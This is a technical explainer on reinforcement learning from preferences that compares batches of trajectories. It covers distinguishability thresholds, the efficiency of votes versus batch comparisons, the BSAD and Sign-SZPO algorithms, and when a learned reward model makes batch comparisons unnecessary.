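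E[ς(r̄(D₁) − r̄(D₀))] ≥ ½ ς(Δ/2),

where D₁ comes from the better policy and Δ is the value gap between the two. The paper defines the threshold as the maximum such gap. That must be a slip, because a condition that holds for all gaps above one value also holds above any larger value, so there is no maximum. The proof treats the threshold as a minimum.

The left-hand side is the strength of the judge's preference for the better policy, averaged over the luck in both batches. It must be at least half as strong as the judge's preference for a guaranteed advantage of Δ/2. This is stricter than requiring the better policy to win more than half the time. An error-free judge has ς = 1/2 for any advantage, however small, so the better policy must win at least 75 per cent of comparisons. In Zhang and Ying's three-action example, the better policy starts to win most single comparisons at a gap of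 0.375, but doesn't win 75 per cent of them until the gap reaches 0.6875. For a logistic judge with γ = 1, the corresponding gaps are 0.277 and 0.34.

The same example shows how batches help. The table gives the calculated gap above which the judge favours the better policy of that pair more than half the time. The calculation assumes that the judge makes no errors and tosses a coin when the averages are equal.

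| M | Error-free judge | Logistic judge, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

With the error-free judge, the gap falls unevenly and rises again at M = 5, for the same reason as in the risky-versus-safe problem. With four trajectories on each side, a single reward of 5 beats the worse policy's total of 4, but with five trajectories it only ties the worse policy's total of 5. The logistic judge's gap falls smoothly because its answers depend on the size of the difference between the totals.

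Zhang and Ying bound the threshold for all pairs of policies in three steps:

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the difference between the batch averages falls below Δ/2 with a probability q of at most exp(−MΔ²/8B²).
2. If the difference is at least Δ/2, the judge's strength of preference for the better policy is at least ς(Δ/2). Otherwise it is −1/2 at worst. The average strength is therefore at least (1 − q)ς(Δ/2) − q/2.
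3. Once the gap is large enough, 1 − q is at least 3/4 and q/2 is at most a quarter of ς(Δ/2). The average strength is then at least half of ς(Δ/2), as the definition requires.

Solving for the gap gives

threshold ≤ (4B/√M) × √(2 ln(2/ς(B/√M))).

Ignoring the logarithm, the bound is proportional to B/√M, so halving the guaranteed threshold takes about four times as many trajectories. This matches the B²/Δ² rule. Zhang and Ying write H instead of B for the return range because they assume that an episode of H steps has a return of at most H.

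The bound is very loose, so it is more useful for showing how the threshold scales than for choosing M. For a nearly error-free judge, it is about 6.7 × B/√M. No value gap can be larger than B, so the bound guarantees nothing until M reaches 45. Guaranteeing a threshold of one tenth of the return range would require about 4,400 trajectories on each side.

### One large batch or many single votes

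Given a hundred trajectories from each policy, a judge can compare the two batches once, or compare the trajectories in a hundred pairs and take a majority vote. If the judge makes no errors and returns are normally distributed, the batch comparison uses the trajectories more efficiently.

Suppose each batch holds 100 trajectories, each return has a standard deviation of 1, and the value gap is 0.2. The difference between the batch averages has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √(2/100), or 0.141, so the judge picks the better policy with probability Φ(1.41), or 92 per cent. When comparing one pair of trajectories, the judge picks it with probability Φ(0.141), or 55.6 per cent. A majority vote over 100 such comparisons is right 87 per cent of the time, and matching the batch's 92 per cent would take about 157.

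Statisticians have studied the same choice since long before RLHF. A majority vote over pairs is a sign test, which counts how many differences are positive and ignores their size. The usual alternative is the t-test, which uses the average difference. The lecture notes *Asymptotic Comparisons of Tests* compare the two when the differences are symmetric around their mean and the effect is small. The efficiency of the sign test relative to the t-test is

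(2 f(0) s)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and f(0) is the height of their probability density at the centre. For a normal distribution, f(0) is 1/(s√(2π)), so the efficiency is 2/π, or 64 per cent. A vote therefore needs π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many trajectories as a batch, which is where the 157 pairs come from. Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Nonparametric e-tests of symmetry*, rebuilt the sign test and two other classical tests using e-values, an alternative to p-values, and obtained the same efficiencies as the classical theory.

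The 64 per cent figure applies to large samples. Dixon (1953), in *Power Functions of the Sign Test and Power Efficiency for Normal Alternatives*, found that the sign test's efficiency falls as the sample grows, so a vote is closer to a batch comparison in efficiency when there are few pairs. In the illustration above, a vote over three pairs does as well as a comparison of batches of 2.25 trajectories would, which is an efficiency of 75 per cent. With one pair, the two methods are identical.

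Whether the vote or the batch needs fewer trajectories depends on the shape of the distribution. If the differences follow a uniform distribution, the formula gives the vote an efficiency of 33 per cent. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fat tails, the vote's efficiency is 200 per cent, so it needs half as many trajectories as the batch. Fat tails favour the vote because an extreme return can shift an average a lot but counts as only one vote.

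Charles Darwin's measurements of maize, which Vovk and Wang reanalyse, are a real example. Darwin grew 15 pairs of plants, each with one from a cross-fertilized seed and one from a self-fertilized seed. The cross-fertilized plant was taller in 13 pairs, and by about 2.6 inches on average over all 15. In the other two pairs, the self-fertilized plant was taller by large margins of 8.4 and 6 inches. A judge would choose the cross-fertilized plants whether comparing average heights or voting pair by pair, but the vote is stronger evidence. If cross-fertilization made no difference, the probability of 13 or more wins would be 0.4 per cent, while Ronald Fisher's test, which uses the sizes of the differences, gives 2.6 per cent.

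A vote of 13 to 2 also conveys more than a batch comparison's single bit, at the price of 15 judgements instead of one.

All of this assumes that the differences are symmetric. With lopsided returns, a majority vote can converge on the worse option, as it does in the risky-versus-safe problem when M = 1. The table shows the calculated chance that most of an error-free judge's votes favour the better option, for different ways of dividing 100 trajectories from each side into batches. The normal returns are the same as in the illustration above.

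| M | Number of queries | Normal returns | Risky versus safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 87% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 20 | 87% | 21% |
| 10 | 10 | 86% | 83% |
| 20 | 5 | 88% | 70% |
| 100 | 1 | 92% | 94% |

For normally distributed returns, how the trajectories are divided into batches makes little difference, so the choice depends mainly on whether trajectories or judgements cost more. In the risky-versus-safe problem, voting works only if each batch has at least seven trajectories.

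### The judge's own mistakes

When the judge makes mistakes, a comparison can be wrong because of luck in the returns or because of the judge's own noise. A larger batch averages out the luck, but the judge's noise remains even when the batch averages equal the policies' true values. As M grows, the probability of a correct answer therefore approaches σ(Δ) instead of 1.

These are the calculated chances of a correct answer for the same normally distributed returns as before, with a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 0.2.

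| M | Logistic judge, γ = 1 | Logistic judge, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.548 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 0.550 | 0.88 |

For the judge with γ = 1, even an unlimited batch adds only 1.4 percentage points, and a batch of ten provides most of that. This judge can barely detect a difference of 0.2 even when the difference is certain. For the judge with γ = 10, the main obstacle is randomness in the returns, so larger batches help a lot.

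Asking the judge more often compensates for its noise. With γ = 1, a majority vote is right 92 per cent of the time after about 380 comparisons of single trajectories, about 220 comparisons of batches of ten, or about 200 comparisons of unlimited batches. Larger batches can therefore almost halve the number of judgements needed. But 220 comparisons of batches of ten use 2,200 trajectories from each policy, nearly six times as many as the single comparisons. Single comparisons are better when returns are symmetric, the judge is this noisy, and trajectories are hard to collect.

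That conclusion doesn't hold for lopsided returns. In the risky-versus-safe problem, the logistic judge with γ = 1 favours the wrong action at M = 1 and M = 2. At M = 3 it prefers the correct, risky action 53 per cent of the time, so a vote over enough comparisons will select that action. The error-free judge needs seven trajectories per batch to get that far. As the batch grows without limit, however, the error-free judge's preference for the risky action approaches 100 per cent, while the logistic judge's approaches only 61 per cent.

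These calculations leave out the possibility that people average large batches less accurately than small ones. If they do, the chance of a correct answer could peak at a moderate M and then decline.

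## How do learning algorithms use batch comparisons, and how well do they work?

Two algorithms learn from batch comparisons without a reward model. Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, finds the best action in each state through a series of comparisons between actions. Sign-SZPO, which Zhang and Ying proposed in 2025, adjusts a neural network's parameters in the direction the judge prefers. In a small simulation, BSAD found the best policy only when its batches were large enough. Sign-SZPO worked well on simulated robots, but Zhang and Ying tested it only with single comparisons.

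### Settling the last step first

BSAD suits problems with few enough states and actions to keep a separate record for each. Suppose the delivery robot first chooses between the park and the road, then at the door chooses between ringing the bell and leaving the parcel outside. BSAD first learns the best doorstep action. It can then compare the routes fairly, because every delivery ends with that action.

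BSAD works from the last step of the episode to the first, and does the following at each one:

1. It uses the earlier part of each episode to reach states that it has rarely visited at the current step. Preferences play no part in this. The algorithm keeps a score for every earlier action, which is high if the action tends to lead to rarely visited states, and takes the action with the highest score.
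2. In each state it reaches, it picks a champion at random from the actions that could still be the best, given the answers so far. It takes this action on M visits to the state, and each time finishes the episode with the actions it has already settled on for later steps.
3. It picks a challenger, which is the action with the best plausible record against the champion, and takes it on the next M visits.
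4. After these 2M visits, the judge compares the two batches and BSAD records which action won. The judge sees only the part of each trajectory from the current step onwards.
5. It repeats the contests until every state has a clear winner, then moves back one step.

BSAD looks for a clear winner by putting a margin of error around each action's share of wins against each rival. After n comparisons between two actions, the margin is √(ι/n), where ι grows logarithmically with the problem's size and the required certainty. An action is the clear winner when its share of wins minus the margin is at least one half against every rival.

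BSAD assumes that a single deterministic policy is best from every state and at every step. It also depends on learning the later steps correctly. If the robot wrongly learns to leave parcels out in the rain, BSAD will then compare the two routes using deliveries that all end with a wet parcel.

### How many episodes BSAD needs

Zhang and colleagues prove that BSAD finds the optimal policy, with a chance of failure proportional to a chosen number δ, if the batches are large enough for the best action to win most comparisons in every state. Leaving out constants and minor logarithms, the number of episodes is at most

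Σₕ S A³ h² M log(1/δ) / (g² p²).

The sum runs over the steps h = 1, …, H. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. For the hardest state and action at step h, g is the probability gap at batch size M, and p is the highest probability of reaching that state under any policy.

The factor M/g² is, up to a constant, the number of trajectories needed for one contest. Telling a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + g from a fair one takes about 1/g² tosses. Each toss corresponds to a query, which uses 2M trajectories. A larger M means more trajectories per query, but it also widens the gap g, which reduces the number of queries. The gap can't exceed one half, so once the judge almost always favours the better action, larger batches only add trajectories.

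The table illustrates this with the calculated amount of data needed to find a clear winner between the two actions in the risky-versus-safe problem. The calculations use B = 10, ε = 0.5, ι = 10 and an error-free judge.

| M | Probability gap | Queries | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.02 | 21,200 | 297,000 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 437 | 8,700 |
| 18 | 0.35 | 82 | 2,900 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 853 | 34,100 |
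| 37 | 0.40 | 64 | 4,700 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 51 | 10,200 |
| 343 | 0.50 | 40 | 27,500 |
| 3,951 | 0.50 | 40 | 316,000 |

The total number of trajectories is lowest at M = 18 and nearly twelve times as high at M = 20, where the gap dips. The last row uses 8B²/Δ², the batch size that Zhang and colleagues prove is always sufficient. Here it takes over a hundred times as many trajectories as M = 18, and also more than M = 7 does, the smallest size that works.

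Fewer queries can mean more work for the judge. Every BSAD episode goes into a batch, so the judge has to look at the end of every one. If this takes a minute per trajectory, the 82 queries at M = 18 take 49 hours and the 51 queries at M = 100 take 170 hours. Large batches save effort only if the judge can evaluate a batch much faster than its trajectories one by one.

The bound also grows with the size of the problem. Two of the three factors of A come from the number of pairs of actions the algorithm may have to compare. The third comes from exploration, as do S and h². Requiring more certainty by reducing δ from one in 20 to one in 2,000 multiplies the bound by only about 2.5. Hard-to-reach states can raise it much more. If even the best policy reaches a state in only one episode out of ten, each visit takes about ten episodes, but the bound rises by a factor of a hundred because p is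 squared.

If M is on the order of B²/Δ², the bound becomes proportional to B²/Δ², as it is for algorithms that observe rewards directly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is almost no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning in the number of episodes it needs, apart from extra factors of A and H. But at this batch size BSAD also relies on a judge who can average thousands of trajectories without error, which an ordinary algorithm doesn't need.

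### BSAD on the risky and safe actions

Zhang and colleagues tested BSAD on the risky-versus-safe problem with B = 10 and a second starting state added. A program simulated the error-free judge, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. With M = 2 and M = 4, BSAD settled on the worse policy. With larger batches, it found the optimal one. As M increased further, the number of episodes it needed first fell and then rose, as the theorem implies.

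The failures at M = 2 and M = 4 show that BSAD's stopping rule doesn't protect against batches that are too small. The rule identifies which action wins more comparisons, and at these sizes that is the safe action. With ι = 10, BSAD would wrongly choose the safe action after about 104 queries at M = 2 and 410 at M = 4, and requiring more certainty would only increase the number of queries before it made the same choice.

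The researchers also compared BSAD with four other methods. Like BSAD, PEPS learns from preferences without a reward model, but it explores for a number of episodes that the user sets in advance. The researchers gave PEPS batch comparisons too. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that observes the rewards. P2R, which Wang, Liu and Jin designed, and REGIME both estimate rewards from preferences. The table gives the average running time on one processor.

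| Method | What it learns from | Running time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| BSAD | batch comparisons | 171 |
| PEPS | batch comparisons | 179 |
| Q-learning | observed rewards | 1,090 |
| REGIME | estimated rewards | 4,614 |
| P2R with Q-learning | estimated rewards | 5,898 |

BSAD performed almost as well as Q-learning and better than both methods that estimate rewards. It also did better than PEPS at every exploration length tested, because it could stop as soon as it had a clear winner.

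These results are weak evidence against reward models. The test problem has two steps and only one real decision, and the running times leave out the judge, who would take far longer than the computer if they were a person. The paper also doesn't say what kind of answers P2R and REGIME received. If they received comparisons of single trajectories from the error-free judge, they could not have learned how large the risky action's occasional win was, and no reward model could have done well.

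### Following the vote through a network's parameters

BSAD keeps a record for every pair of actions in every state. This is impossible for a language model because every possible beginning of a text is a different state. Sign-SZPO instead searches over the policy's parameters θ, the d numbers that determine how a neural network turns states into actions. "SZPO" stands for stochastic zeroth-order policy optimization, and "zeroth-order" means that the method never calculates a derivative.

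In each update, Sign-SZPO draws a random direction v and changes the parameters slightly to get a second policy, θ′ = θ + μv. It runs both policies to produce N pairs of batches, with one batch of M trajectories from each policy in every pair. The judge picks the better batch in each pair. The parameters then move by αv if the changed policy wins the majority of pairs, and by −αv if it loses.

For example, take a policy with two parameters, and suppose that its value rises by 3 for every unit increase in the first and by 4 for every unit increase in the second. The gradient, ∇V, is then (3, 4). If v is (1, −0.5), the change in value is proportional to 3 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. The changed policy is better, so Sign-SZPO steps towards it. This raises the first parameter, which helps, but lowers the second, which does harm. Over many random directions these errors cancel out. If the vote is always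 right, the average direction is

E[sign(∇V · v) v] = √(2/π) × ∇V/‖∇V‖,

which here is (0.48, 0.64) and points the same way as the gradient.

Sign-SZPO uses only the sign of the value difference, so it doesn't require the link function. Zhang and Ying designed it this way because nobody knows the exact link function of a human judge. The drawback is that steps don't get shorter as the policy approaches its best, so the step size α has to shrink over time.

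Their convergence result limits the length of the gradient, which is zero when no small change to the parameters would improve the policy. Such a policy may still be worse than a very different one. After T updates, the expected length of the gradient, at an update picked at random, is at most of the order of

√d × [√(H/T) + 1/(c N^(1/4)) + √H / M^(1/4)],

leaving out logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode and also the largest possible return. The constant c is the slope of the link function at zero, or 1 if the slope is greater than that.

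Halving the first term of the bound takes four times as many updates, halving the second takes 16 times as many queries per update, and halving the third takes batches 16 times as large. Halving the whole bound would therefore take 64 times as many queries in total and 1,024 times as many trajectories.

The fourth root of M comes from taking a square root twice. The distinguishability threshold shrinks only with the square root of M, and the two policies have to differ by more than this threshold for the vote to be reliable. That rules out very small values of μ. But if μ is large, the gradient at θ no longer describes the difference between the policies well. Ignoring constants, the total error is

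threshold/μ + μd,

which is smallest when μ = √(threshold/d). The error is then 2√(d × threshold), so it falls with the square root of a quantity that itself falls with the square root of M.

Queries and batch size reduce different terms in this bound, so one can't replace the other. A run of 1,000 updates with ten single comparisons in each uses 10,000 queries and 20,000 trajectories. Raising the batch size M from 1 to 16 halves the third term with the same number of queries, but the run then needs 320,000 trajectories. Using those trajectories for 160,000 single comparisons would instead halve the second term and leave the third unchanged.

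The third term describes the worst case, and it disappears if the judge's link function is linear over the whole range of returns. The threshold also matters less early in training, when small changes to the parameters can change the policy's value a lot. As the policy improves, these differences shrink until the judge can no longer detect them. A run could begin with small batches and enlarge them when progress slows, although Zhang and Ying didn't test this.

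### Estimating the size of the difference

Sign-SZPO's predecessor is ZPG, Zhang and Ying's algorithm from 2024. In ZPG, J judges compare each of N pairs of single trajectories, and the algorithm estimates the difference in return within each pair from the share of judges who prefer each trajectory. ZPG updates the parameters in much the same way as Sign-SZPO, but takes a larger step when the average difference is larger.

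In the risky-versus-safe problem, suppose the current policy always plays safe and the changed policy always takes the risk. The risky trajectory is better by 9 in one pair out of ten and worse by 0.5 in the others. If ZPG recovers these differences correctly, their average is

0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45,

which is the true value gap, so ZPG steps towards the risky action. With an error-free judge, Sign-SZPO would need at least seven trajectories on each side to do the same.

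ZPG works here only if the judges make mistakes and ZPG is given how often they make them. If the judges never disagreed and ZPG still used a logistic link, it would treat every win as the largest possible one, because it caps differences at the return range. It would record a difference of 10 in one pair out of ten and −10 in the rest, for an average of −8, and step towards the safe action.

ZPG also needs many answers. Zhang and Ying bound the square of the gradient's length by terms of the order of

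Hd/T + d²√(log J)/√J + Hd√d/√N.

Bringing the square below a target η could take about d⁸H³/η⁵ answers, again ignoring logarithms. For a network with 6,000 parameters, d⁸ alone is more than 10³⁰. This bound doesn't predict how many answers training needs in practice, since Zhang and Ying later trained networks of this size with ZPG on about 100,000 simulated answers. The bound for Sign-SZPO is also a worst case and may be far too high as well.

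Zhang and Ying tested ZPG in a GridWorld, a grid of 25 squares where some squares carry a random reward or penalty. The policy moved through the grid for 20 steps, and each move had a 0.4 probability of going in the opposite direction to the one intended. For every update, 1,000 simulated judges compared each of 1,000 pairs of trajectories, for a million answers. ZPG's final policy had an average return of 1.94. The usual pipeline, which uses a reward model and the standard algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO), reached 1.80. DPO applied to newly generated trajectories reached 1.71, and ordinary DPO ended at −4.13.

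The number of judges per pair mattered little in this experiment. With a different link function, ZPG reached 2.13 with 1,000 judges and 2.02 with 100, although training was less steady with 100.

In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, an outside group (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) had less success with ZPG. The original code was not available, so they wrote their own version and ran it in a similar GridWorld with up to 500 simulated judges per pair. They report that they could not tune it to match their own algorithm, which uses the policy's action probabilities to predict preferences. Their description of the experiment suggests a possible reason: they let the majority of the panel decide each preference, but ZPG needs the panel's split to estimate how large a difference is. If their version received only the majority's choice, it lacked that information.

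### Sign-SZPO on simulated robots

Zhang and Ying tested Sign-SZPO mainly on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, which had to move forward for up to 1,000 steps. Every method started from a policy trained to imitate 30 expert runs and then made 1,000 updates. As in all the experiments with BSAD and ZPG, the judges were programs with access to the true returns, so none of these results shows how the algorithms would perform with human judges.

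The judges followed a logistic link function in one version of the test and a linear one in the other. ZPG, DPO and the reward model all assumed a logistic link, which was wrong in the linear version. The evolution strategy in the table changes the policy at random and keeps whichever version the judges prefer. The figures are the final policy's average return over 50 runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
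|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| DPO on new trajectories | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

Sign-SZPO and ZPG did far better than the other methods. When the judges changed from a logistic to a linear link, Sign-SZPO's score fell by about 50 points on each robot, while ZPG's fell by 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper. With the linear link, Sign-SZPO clearly outperformed ZPG on HalfCheetah, but their confidence intervals overlapped slightly on Hopper. ZPG still learned well with the wrong link function because it usually estimated the sign of the difference correctly and got only the size wrong, which made its steps too long or too short.

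Each update used only one pair of trajectories, but 101 simulated judges compared that pair, which made the feedback less noisy. If one HalfCheetah trajectory's return was 100 higher than the other's, a single logistic judge would prefer it 57 per cent of the time, while a majority of the 101 judges would prefer it about 93 per cent of the time. The whole run used 2,000 trajectories and 101,000 answers.

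Zhang and Ying also ran two smaller tests. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, they set N to 1, 4, 16 and 64, and Sign-SZPO learned faster with more comparisons per update. In a GridWorld with random disturbances, Sign-SZPO did almost as well as the best competing methods when they had the right link function. When they had the wrong one, Sign-SZPO finished with a better policy than DPO or PPO and learned faster than ZPG, which eventually reached a similar return.

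### Why single comparisons were enough

The experiments in these four environments compared only single trajectories (M = 1). They support following the sign of a vote, but they don't test whether larger batches improve the result. The CartPole test varied the number of comparisons but not the batch size.

Zhang and Ying's explanation rests on mostly deterministic simulators, regular rewards and policies still far from the optimum. This is plausible for HalfCheetah, where the same controls lead to similar runs and a return adds up the rewards from 1,000 steps. It is less obvious for Hopper, where a fall ends the episode early and can skew the returns. They didn't estimate the threshold in any of the four environments or repeat a run with larger batches, so the explanation remains untested.

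Moves in GridWorld were partly random, so determinism can't explain that result. With the linear link, however, single comparisons should be enough in theory, because the link stayed linear for differences in return of up to 25, and ten-step trajectories in that grid would rarely differ by more. The version with a logistic link is better evidence that M = 1 can work in a random environment, but its rewards came from a symmetric distribution, so rare large gains were unlikely to determine which policy was better.

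The risky-versus-safe problem would be a harder test. Suppose the current policy takes the risky action with probability x and the changed policy takes it with probability y. With an error-free judge and single trajectories, the changed policy's share of wins minus the current policy's share is

−0.8(y − x).

Whenever the change makes the risky action more likely, the changed policy loses more comparisons than it wins. Sign-SZPO with M = 1 would therefore drift towards always choosing the safe action, which is the worst policy available. A larger N would only make this drift more consistent.

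Batches would correct this, but they might need many more than the seven trajectories that are enough to compare the two actions directly. Suppose the policy always plays safe and the change makes it take the risky action 10 per cent of the time. Most trajectories in the two batches are then identical, and only a few show the effect of the change. If the judge breaks ties between averages at random, the changed policy wins 46 per cent of comparisons at M = 1 and only 24 per cent at M = 20. It first wins more than half at M = 69. An algorithm that improves a policy through small changes can therefore need far larger batches than one that, like BSAD, compares the actions directly.

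## If a reward model is learned, does anyone still need to compare batches?

Often nobody needs to, because a reward model fitted to comparisons of single trajectories predicts the return of each trajectory, and the learner can average those predictions over a batch. This works if the size of the differences in return can be inferred from the judge's mistakes, the learner interprets those mistakes correctly, and the comparisons cover the behaviour that matters. When one of these conditions fails, comparing batches can sometimes compensate.

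### Letting the learner do the averaging

To estimate a policy's value from a reward model r̂, the learner runs the policy K times and averages the predictions:

V̂(π) = (r̂(τ₁) + … + r̂(τ_K)) / K.

K serves the same purpose as M in a batch comparison, but raising it adds no work for the judge, because a computer can easily average even ten thousand predictions.

The risky-versus-safe problem with B = 10 and ε = 0.5 has three outcomes: a large payment of 10, a safe payment of 1 and a small payment of 0.5. A logistic judge with γ = 1 prefers the large payment to the safe one with probability 0.99988, and the safe one to the small one with probability 0.622. Inverting the link function converts these probabilities into payment differences of 9 and 0.5. The learner observes that the risky action produces the large payment one time in ten, so it correctly calculates that the risky action's average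 payment is 0.45 higher. A majority vote over the same judge's answers would pick the safe action.

ZPG also recovers differences from the judge's mistakes, but it needs new comparisons for every new pair of policies. A learned reward model can be reused. If a small change to a policy makes it take the risky action 10 per cent of the time, the model predicts a gain of 0.045 without further comparisons, whereas Sign-SZPO needed batches of 69 to detect that change with an error-free judge.

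The difference of 9 is hard to measure, because the judge picks the safe payment over the large one only about once in 8,100 comparisons. But the learner doesn't need the exact figure. If the small payment is known to be 0.5 worse than the safe one, the risky action is better whenever the large payment leads the safe one by more than 4.5. At a lead of 4.5, the judge would pick the safe payment once in 91 comparisons, so about 270 comparisons in which it always picks the large one are enough to rule out a smaller lead with 95 per cent confidence.

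### What the guarantees assume

Theorists have proved that comparing single trajectories is enough in several settings. P2R, a method by Wang and colleagues, turns a judge's comparisons into the numerical rewards that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs. It keeps every reward function that fits the judge's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the return of a new trajectory, P2R checks whether these functions give roughly the same difference in return between that trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, P2R passes that difference to the algorithm. If they don't, it has the judge compare the two trajectories many times, converts the share of wins into a difference in return, and discards the functions that no longer fit.

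With P2R, the algorithm needs no more episodes than it would if it could observe rewards, provided that it tolerates small errors in them. The number of queries is at most of the order of

d² / (α² g²),

leaving out logarithms. Here d measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, g is the error that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the link function over the range of possible differences. The proof assumes that the learner knows the link function and that the true reward function is in the set.

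A small slope can make this guarantee very weak. Two returns in the risky-versus-safe problem can differ by 9.5, where the logistic curve has a slope of 0.000075, so 1/α² is about 180 million. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a more local measure of the slope could replace α. The calculation above also suggests this, because its result depended on whether the lead exceeded 4.5, where the slope is about 150 times as large.

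Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a similar result for a logistic judge when the return is a weighted sum of d known features. In each round, their algorithm compares one trajectory from its new policy with one from its previous policy, refits the weights, adds random variation to encourage exploration, and computes the next policy. Over T rounds, the average shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of √(κd³/T), again ignoring logarithmic factors, so running four times as many rounds halves the bound. Here κ is one divided by the smallest slope.

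*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) allows much more general reward functions. It proves a guarantee for a learner that sees only one reward for each complete trajectory, and extends it to Bradley–Terry preferences between pairs of trajectories. The guarantee assumes that the learner's sets of reward and value functions are rich enough, and that a single dataset could cover the states and actions that all the candidate policies reach.

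They also find that the usual pipeline, in which the learner first fits a reward model and only then decides what to explore, can get stuck collecting uninformative data. In the worst case, no number of samples is then enough. Their algorithm instead chooses the reward model and the value function together, favouring optimistic combinations that still fit the data, so the learner tries behaviour that might turn out to be good.

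A learner with a fixed dataset can't collect more data to check its estimates, so it has to be pessimistic. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that such a learner needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best policy. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state and how often the dataset does. If the best policy takes a particular action in a particular state in half its episodes, and the dataset contains this in one episode out of 200, C is at least 100. With single comparisons instead of numerical outcomes, the dependence on H and C stays the same, apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

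These guarantees rely on the return being a sum of rewards for individual steps. Ren and Xie show that if a trajectory succeeds only when all H of its steps succeed, a learner with a fixed dataset may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, or about a million for 20 steps. Comparing batches would not help, because the learner in this result already sees the outcome of each trajectory, which is more informative than a batch comparison.

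### Why batches can teach less about rewards

Suppose the return is a weighted sum of features, r(τ) = θ·φ(τ). For the delivery robot, the features φ could be the promptness of a delivery and the condition of the parcel, and the learner wants to find the weights θ. Let x be the average features of one batch minus the average features of the other. A logistic judge with γ = 1 prefers the first batch with probability σ(θ·x). The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one answer narrows down θ, is

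I = σ′(θ·x) x xᵀ,

where σ′ is the slope of the link function and never exceeds 1/4. Ignoring the slope for now, the information about a feature's weight grows with the square of the difference in that feature. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues add up the same matrices, x xᵀ, to keep track of what their algorithm has learned.

Averaging makes x smaller. If the two policies have mean features m₁ and m₀ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀, then for independent trajectories

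E[x xᵀ] = (m₁ − m₀)(m₁ − m₀)ᵀ + (Σ₁ + Σ₀)/M.

When both batches come from the same policy, the means cancel and leave only 2Σ/M, which shrinks as M grows. If the policies differ, only the difference in means remains in a large batch. This gives information about just one combination of the weights, θ·(m₁ − m₀), which is the value gap Δ. Comparing very large batches therefore shows which of the two policies is better, but gives almost no help in evaluating a third.

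For example, suppose promptness averages 6 under one delivery policy and 5 under the other, with a standard deviation of 1 under both. The parcel's condition averages 5 under both, with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the expected squared difference in each feature.

| M | Promptness | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

Single deliveries often differ in the parcel's condition, so the judge's choices between them reveal how much condition matters to the judge. Batches of 100 hardly differ in condition, so comparing them reveals little about this. The learner can choose between these two policies without that information, but will need it if it later considers a policy that damages parcels.

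The loss is even greater for a fixed number of trajectories. A hundred deliveries on each side can make 100 single comparisons, which total 800 in the condition column, or one batch comparison, which gives 0.08. The batch gives a ten-thousandth as much because batching divides both the squared difference and the number of comparisons by M.

### When the judge is almost certain

The slope of the logistic function changes the result when single comparisons are too easy. A logistic judge who compares the large payment with the safe one almost always gives the same answer, whether the lead is 9 or 12. The slope at a lead of 9 is 0.00012, so each answer provides very little information about the size of the lead.

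Diluting the large payment makes the judge less certain. If one batch contains a large payment and three small ones, and the other contains four safe payments, the averages differ by (9 − 1.5)/4 = 1.875. The judge prefers the mixed batch 87 per cent of the time. One answer now carries this much information about the large payment's lead:

(1/4)² × σ′(1.875) = 0.0072.

This is 58 times what a single comparison provides. If the value of the small payment is already known, estimating the lead with a standard error of 1 takes about 8,100 single comparisons but only about 140 of these batch comparisons.

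A trajectory with an intermediate return would have a similar effect. If the problem also had an outcome worth 5.5, the learner could measure the lead in two halves and would need about 370 single comparisons. Batches are therefore most useful when a wide gap separates ordinary outcomes from rare, extreme ones. The calculation also assumes that the judge can average four payments without adding error.

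### Order and scale

An error-free judge gives the learner no mistakes to interpret, so single comparisons reveal only the order of the three payments. The learner still gets a reward model, but the spacing between its values comes from the fitting procedure. If the learner fits a logistic model to equal numbers of comparisons of every pair, with the usual penalty on extreme predictions, both the data and the penalty are symmetric. The model therefore places the safe payment at 0, halfway between the large payment at c and the small one at −c. This gives the risky action a value of 0.1c − 0.9c = −0.8c, so the learner picks the safe one.

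Comparing batches can reveal the scale. Comparing one large and one small payment with two safe ones shows whether the safe payment is above or below their midpoint, and other proportions locate it more precisely. One large payment and 15 small ones total 17.5, which is more than 16 safe payments, while one large payment and 31 small ones total 25.5, which is less than 32 safe payments. The safe payment must therefore lie between 1/32 and 1/16 of the way from the small payment to the large one, and its true position is 1/19 of the way.

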